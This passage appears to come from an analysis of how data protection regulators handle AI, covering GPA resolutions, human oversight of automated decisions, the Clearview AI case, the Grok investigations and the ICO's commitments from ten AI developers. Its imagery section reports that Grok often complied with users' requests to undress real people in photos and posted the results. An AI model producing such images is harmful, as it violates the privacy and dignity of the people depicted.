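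The resolution also covers distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of an existing one. If the existing model reproduces a person's details, they can pass into the new model without anyone scraping that person's profile again, and the second developer may not know it has them. The members noted "with concern" that companies were distilling models without an appropriate legal basis.

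They asked developers to consider whether they could train a model without personal data, and to tell people the categories and sources of the data, how long they will keep it and who else will receive it. They also wanted safeguards to detect and prevent attempts to extract personal data from a model.

The 2025 text is weaker than the 2023 resolution on some points. It does not require proof of legality and safety before launch, or call for outside audits. The 2023 resolution told developers to exclude false information, whereas the 2025 text calls for "reasonable steps" in proportion to the risk and accepts that disclaimers may be appropriate in some high-risk uses. This is more realistic, but it also gives companies more room to argue that they have done enough.

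The resolution on human oversight is the more practical of the two Seoul texts. In 2020 GPA members had already urged organisations to name a person who could deal with concerns about automated decisions, and a 2023 resolution on AI and employment supported meaningful human review of employers' decisions. Neither text settled what makes oversight meaningful. That question also matters in UK law, because under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 a decision counts as solely automated, and so needs special safeguards, if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

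The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) offers six considerations. The person overseeing a decision needs real power to change it without fear of repercussions, a clear role, relevant expertise, and enough time and information. Oversight must happen early enough to prevent or reduce harm. The organisation should judge its overseers by how carefully they worked, regardless of what they decided.

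A bank's software might recommend refusing 200 loans a day, with one employee to approve the refusals. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she would have 2.4 minutes for each. She would probably agree with the software nearly every time, partly for lack of time and partly because people tend to trust a machine's answer, which is known as automation bias. The bank could claim that a human made every decision, but that claim would look very weak under the resolution's considerations.

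The members also suggested testing this through "secret shopping", in which the bank inserts some deliberately wrong recommendations among the real ones and counts how many the employee catches. If she misses most of them, the oversight is not working. Where decisions are too fast or numerous to review individually, the bank should consider alternatives, such as checking a sample. The members added that oversight cannot make up for a system that is badly designed or unsuitable.

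### The question of legitimate interests

All these texts can be criticised for repeating principles that most of the authorities already enforce and saying little about the points on which companies and regulators disagree. On training data, that criticism is largely justified. In the preamble to the 2025 resolution on training data, the members objected four times to practices that lack "an appropriate legal basis", but they did not explain when a developer that scrapes public pages would have one. Neither that resolution nor the 2023 one contains the phrase "legitimate interests".

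Two regulators could apply the resolution faithfully to Jane's case and reach different answers. Building a chatbot is probably a legitimate purpose, but whether the developer needs her profile is debatable, since it could presumably manage without any one profile but perhaps not without all 10 million. The developer then has to weigh its interests against hers. It is unclear whether it would help to have removed her name or offered an opt-out that she never heard about, or whether it matters that she is a nurse and not a cabinet minister.

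As with the scraping statements, differences between national laws prevented a common answer, but the GPA's members could rule out some bad arguments. A developer can no longer tell any of these regulators that public data is free to take, or that it is waiting for an AI law, without contradicting a text that their association adopted. The Future of Privacy Forum also thought that a consensus on evaluating AI by its risks seemed to be holding. All three resolutions of 2025, including the third, on digital education, discussed AI in terms of risk and dealt with bias.

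The complaint about vagueness applies least to the Global Privacy Assembly's resolution on human oversight. It sets out tests that a company can fail and that an inspector could already use. The members probably found it easier to be specific because they were describing good practice inside an organisation and did not have to decide whether a whole way of building AI was lawful.

### Brussels and AI agents

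The GPA addressed AI again in Brussels in November 2026. According to the CNIL's *AI and Education*, published on 3 December, members adopted separate resolutions on AI in education and agentic AI, along with texts on privacy-enhancing technologies and on data protection in the fight against money laundering.

The education resolution came from a working group that the CNIL chairs. Its 11 principles begin with the best interests of the child and also cover automated decisions and the contracts under which schools buy software. Including contracts is sensible, because a school has more influence over a supplier before it signs than afterwards. The members also committed to emphasising the need for a legal framework for AI in schools.

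The CNIL does not name the sponsors of either AI resolution, so its account does not show what part, if any, the ICO played in them. Someone from the UK spoke in Brussels on a panel about protecting children from online harm, but Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026) does not name the speaker's organisation.

Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as reading someone's email and booking a trip. Agentic AI was already a strong focus of the Seoul meeting, according to the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, though no resolution adopted there was devoted to it. The CNIL gives only the subject of the Brussels resolution.

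If Jane connects an AI agent to her mailbox and asks it to organise her week, it may read a message in which her friend Tom mentions his operation. Only Jane has agreed to this, and Tom probably has no idea that it has happened. Her instruction is also so broad that almost any use of the mailbox might fall within it. In *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (September 2026), Minssen argues that agentic systems challenge the assumptions about consent and purpose limitation that privacy laws depend on, as well as the distinction between personal and non-personal data.

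The 2025 ideas on oversight are also hard to apply here. An agent may take dozens of small actions before Jane looks at any of them, and checking a sample afterwards helps little if the agent has already forwarded Tom's message to her employer.

Several technology companies had planned to train their models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from people's private messages, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026). The regulator told them that such training breaches the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. It also told them not to train on special category data, such as health information, unless they fully comply with the GDPR, and is still discussing this with them.

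This is much more definite than anything in the G7 or GPA texts on training, but private messages are an easier case than public profiles because few people would expect a company to train AI on their email. The Irish regulator acted as the companies' lead authority for the EU and the European Economic Area. It did not mention UK users in its statement, and the ICO has to reach its own view on them.

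## From joint statements to investigations and enforcement

Regulators use joint statements to tell a whole industry how they understand the law. In a joint investigation, they establish facts about one company, and each regulator then decides whether the company broke the law in that regulator's country. The talks with social media companies after the 2023 scraping statement fell between the two, since the regulators approached six named companies but made no findings about them.

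In a joint investigation, staff from two authorities can agree on one set of questions, read the same answers and divide up the technical work. This saves effort and makes it harder for the company to give each regulator a different story. But each regulator can still use only its own legal powers. In June 2025, for example, the ICO and Canada's privacy commissioner finished a joint investigation of the genetic testing company 23andMe, after a hacker got into customers' accounts. Both found that its security had been inadequate. The ICO fined the company £2.31 million, but Canada's private-sector privacy law gives the commissioner no power to impose fines.

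### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs from social networks and other websites to build a facial recognition database. Its software turns each face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. A police officer can upload a still from a security camera, and the software shows the closest matches with links to the pages they came from, which may reveal the person's name, employer and friends. Someone who has never posted a picture can still be in the database if a friend posted one of them.

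The ICO and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner opened a joint investigation into Clearview AI in July 2020. Police in both countries had tried the company's facial recognition service. The two regulators shared their evidence and then reached separate decisions.

Australia's decision came first, in October 2021. The regulator found that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent and by unfair means. It ordered the company to stop collecting Australians' images and destroy those it had, but did not fine it. The next month, the ICO announced that it intended to fine Clearview just over £17 million. The final fine, in May 2022, was £7,552,800. The ICO found that Clearview had no lawful basis, had not told people what it was doing and had no process for deleting data after a time. It also ordered the company to stop collecting UK residents' data from the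 public internet and to delete what it held.

Clearview appealed in both countries, and the tribunals had to answer different questions about the same conduct. Australian law applied if Clearview carried on business in Australia. In May 2023 an Australian tribunal decided that it did, partly because Clearview's software repeatedly collected images from servers there. Clearview later dropped its challenge. In August 2024 the Australian regulator announced that it would take no further action, although its order against Clearview still stood.

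UK data protection law applies to a company with no British base if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. By the time of the fine, Clearview had no UK customers. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO's decisions, accepted that Clearview's clients used the service to monitor people and that Clearview's own work was related to this. But it ruled against the ICO because the clients were foreign governments and their contractors. The tribunal held that their activities, and Clearview's work for them, fell outside the UK and EU versions of the GDPR.

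The ICO appealed to the Upper Tribunal and won in October 2025. The judges held that the exclusion Clearview relied on protects matters that EU countries had kept for themselves, such as national security, and does not cover a private company merely because its customers are foreign police forces. They also interpreted "monitoring" broadly to include collecting and sorting data by machine for possible later use.

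The Upper Tribunal's ruling was about jurisdiction, although *Data Privacy Newsletter November 2025* (2025) reports it under a headline about the tribunal upholding the fine. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide Clearview's remaining grounds of appeal. More than five years after the investigation began, no tribunal had decided whether Clearview broke UK data protection law, and the company did not have to pay the fine.

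Even a final victory for the ICO might bring in no money. Clearview has no UK office, and American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties. France's experience is discouraging. Its regulator fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not shown that it had complied.

The Upper Tribunal's ruling is still very useful to the ICO because it settled a point that no joint statement could have. Unless a higher court disagrees, a foreign company that builds a searchable database of people in Britain can no longer escape UK law by selling only to foreign police.

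### The statement on AI-generated imagery

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. On 23 February the authorities in the GPA's Enforcement Cooperation Working Group published a joint statement on realistic AI images and videos of identifiable people made without their knowledge and consent. They singled out image generators that social media platforms make widely available, but did not name Grok.

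The ICO's *International Data Protection Authorities issue joint statement on privacy risks* (2026) describes the statement as the united position of 61 authorities, including the ICO. Nearly four times as many authorities signed it as signed the 2024 scraping statement. The signatories included the European Data Protection Board and thirteen national regulators from EU countries, including Ireland's. Again, no American authority signed. Australia's national regulator, which had started the work on scraping, did not sign either, though Queensland's state regulator did.

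The EDPS's text of the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026) gives four expectations of organisations that develop or use these systems:

- They should have robust safeguards against the misuse of personal information and against harmful images, particularly of children.
- They should be open about what the system can do, what uses they allow and what happens to people who misuse it.
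- They should give people an effective way to have harmful content removed, and respond rapidly.
- They should add stronger protection for children and explain the risks in language that suits the reader's age.

These are much less detailed than the controls in the scraping statements. The signatories do not say, for example, whether it would be enough for a developer to refuse requests that mention undressing, or to run a second program that checks each finished image before anyone sees it. They set no deadline and did not ask companies to reply. The shorter text probably made it easier to get 61 signatures in a few weeks.

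The signatories also aim, as far as their laws allow, to share information about their "approaches", which can include enforcement, but this is a weaker commitment than a promise to exchange evidence.

### The Grok investigations

The ICO had already gone further by itself on 3 February, when it opened formal investigations into X Internet Unlimited Company, the Dublin company that handles the data of X's European users, and X.AI LLC, which develops Grok. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO is examining how the companies used personal data in relation to Grok and the system's potential to produce harmful sexualised images and video.

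Data protection law applies to a faked picture because the photograph the user supplies is personal data. The faked picture is also personal data if people can recognise the person in it, even though it is false. The ICO can ask what lawful basis the companies had for using the data, whether the use was fair, and whether they built in safeguards before releasing the feature. If it finds a breach, it can order changes and impose a fine.

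Other regulators also investigated. In January, Canada's privacy commissioner extended an existing investigation of X to cover the images and xAI. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into X Internet Unlimited Company on 17 February. Because the UK has left the EU's one-stop shop, the Dublin company must answer to both the Irish and British regulators. They apply laws with nearly the same wording but may reach different results. The British, Canadian and Irish authorities all signed the February statement, which gives them a reason to share information.

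The ICO's investigation was still under way on 8 October 2026, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). Eight months is a long wait for someone whose faked picture is still circulating, although it is short compared with the Clearview case.

### What ten AI developers changed or promised

The ICO has mostly negotiated with the rest of the industry. In 2025 it set up a programme to supervise developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies use to build chatbots and other products. Stan reports that it chose 11 developers based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. One was xAI, but the ICO paused its supervision of the company when it began the formal investigation.

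On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that the other ten developers had "made, or committed to make" changes. Seven are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple), and the others are Canada's Cohere, China's DeepSeek and Britain's Stability AI. According to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), the developers are to explain their use of data more clearly, make it easier for people to use their rights, and assess their safeguards more strictly.

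The ICO's wording does not make clear how many of the changes have already been made. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives one example of a completed change and one of a promised change. Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for people who do not use its products, to explain why it uses personal data at different stages of developing a model. Apple has said that it will update its privacy documents and its legitimate interests assessment, which records why it thinks its interests justify using personal data. The additions will cover its purposes for using training data, its safety measures and the filters that keep some data out. Privacy Laws & Business says that the other eight companies have made changes, but does not describe them.

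Both examples concern what companies write about their AI training. This information is useful because people cannot object to a use they have never heard of, but it does not mean that Anthropic or Apple now collects less personal data.

The ICO also admits that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with UK data protection law, and it is raising the matter with the government. It may therefore be asking ministers to consider whether the law should change, while it asks developers to obey the law as it is. Poireault notes the ICO's warning that people can extract a model's training data, which may include passwords and API keys, the codes that let one program use another.

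No report of the programme mentions a foreign regulator taking part. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has done similar work separately, and its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) draws lessons from its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025. Most of the ten developers operate in both countries, so the two regulators have probably asked the same companies many of the same questions.

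### Where UK and EU expectations differ

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted draft guidelines on scraping for generative AI on 7 July 2026 and put them out for consultation. The ICO published its own expectations of developers with the October announcement. In *Mind the gap*, a comparison for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Jameson concludes that the two broadly agree but differ in practical detail, in the documents they require and in how they treat special category data.

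The ICO and the EDPB agree on the main question of lawful basis. The *Information Commissioner's Office response to the consultation series on generative AI* (December 2024) treats legitimate interests as the only basis realistically open to a developer that trains on scraped data, provided the developer can pass the three-part test. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* also start from legitimate interests and apply the same test.

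The EDPB says developers can collect less data by considering artificial data first, defining exactly what they want to collect, and leaving out websites that clearly oppose scraping or whose structure means they hold certain kinds of data. To keep the data accurate, developers should use reliable sources and record when they collected each item. They may not have to inform each person individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

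Special category data poses a harder problem because anyone who scrapes widely will collect some and, as Jameson points out, no exception in the GDPR fits model training neatly. The EDPB proposes, based on a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about search engines, that the strict prohibition may not apply to incidental collection, depending on the case. The developer's activity must resemble a search engine's, it must not have intended to collect such data, it must have had real difficulty knowing in advance that it would, and it must take measures to stop the data from spreading. A developer that scraped a cancer patients' forum would not qualify, because it should have expected to find health information there.

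Jameson calls the subject "a known problem without a solution". The EDPB's guidelines do not bind the ICO, but the 2019 judgment predates the end of the Brexit transition and remains part of UK case law unless a higher court departs from it. The ICO could therefore argue for the same route. The comparison between training a chatbot and running a search engine is open to doubt, because a model absorbs the content of a page rather than sending people to it, as a search engine does.

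Osborne Clarke's earlier comparison, *Artificial intelligence*, describes the ICO's consultation response as more in-depth than the EDPB's opinion of December 2024. But it found that only the EDPB addressed whether a company that deploys somebody else's model may inherit liability if the developer trained it unlawfully. This would matter to a British bank that buys a chatbot, for example.

### Commitments or penalties

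The ICO argues that negotiation changes products while people are using them. The ICO (2026) said in January that its engagement had led to changes in generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and had stopped some uses of data until the companies could meet their obligations. It added that an estimated 18 million people in the UK use AI and would benefit, but this figure does not measure how much better off any of them are.

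Negotiation can be fast. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on British users' posts after the ICO raised concerns. Meta went ahead that autumn with a simpler objection form, and the ICO made clear that it had not approved the training. Regulators have also promoted negotiation as cheaper, as they did when they submitted the scraping talks for a GPA award. Negotiation can also reach companies that a fine might not. DeepSeek is on the list of ten, although the ICO would have great trouble collecting money from it.

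The advantage in speed is smaller than it looks. Stan puts the scrutiny of foundation model developers at two years, and some of the promised results have not yet been delivered. The Clearview case took longer mainly because Clearview contested it, and the ten developers had much less to contest.

Verification is the more serious weakness. Anyone can read Anthropic's new policy, but Apple's promised description of its filters will not show whether they work. An inspector could test them by planting invented phone numbers in a sample of pages and counting how many get through. The ICO says it is monitoring the commitments but has not announced any such test. Breaking a commitment is not itself an offence, so the ICO would still have to prove that the company broke the law.

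Critics doubt that the ICO would try to take enforcement action. In autumn 2025 the campaign group Open Rights Group coordinated a letter from more than 70 organisations and experts, who told Parliament that the ICO's enforcement had collapsed. The signatories were responding to the ICO's decision not to formally investigate the Ministry of Defence over a leak that endangered Afghans who had worked with British forces. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists the limits of regulatory action, a lack of transparency and a lack of effective remedies among the problems with existing protections.

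According to Poireault, the ICO responds that it will intervene where organisations cause avoidable harm or go ahead without adequate safeguards. Its move from supervising xAI to formally investigating it gives that statement some credibility. If the case ends without a penalty or a binding order, the other ten developers will have less reason to keep their promises.

The ICO has continued to negotiate in the meantime. Meta launched Muse, a consumer AI agent, in the UK in November 2026, shortly after the GPA adopted its resolution on agentic AI. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, so that the regulator can examine the technology and users' feedback as the product develops. The ICO did not say what Meta must report, how often, or what would happen if it stopped.
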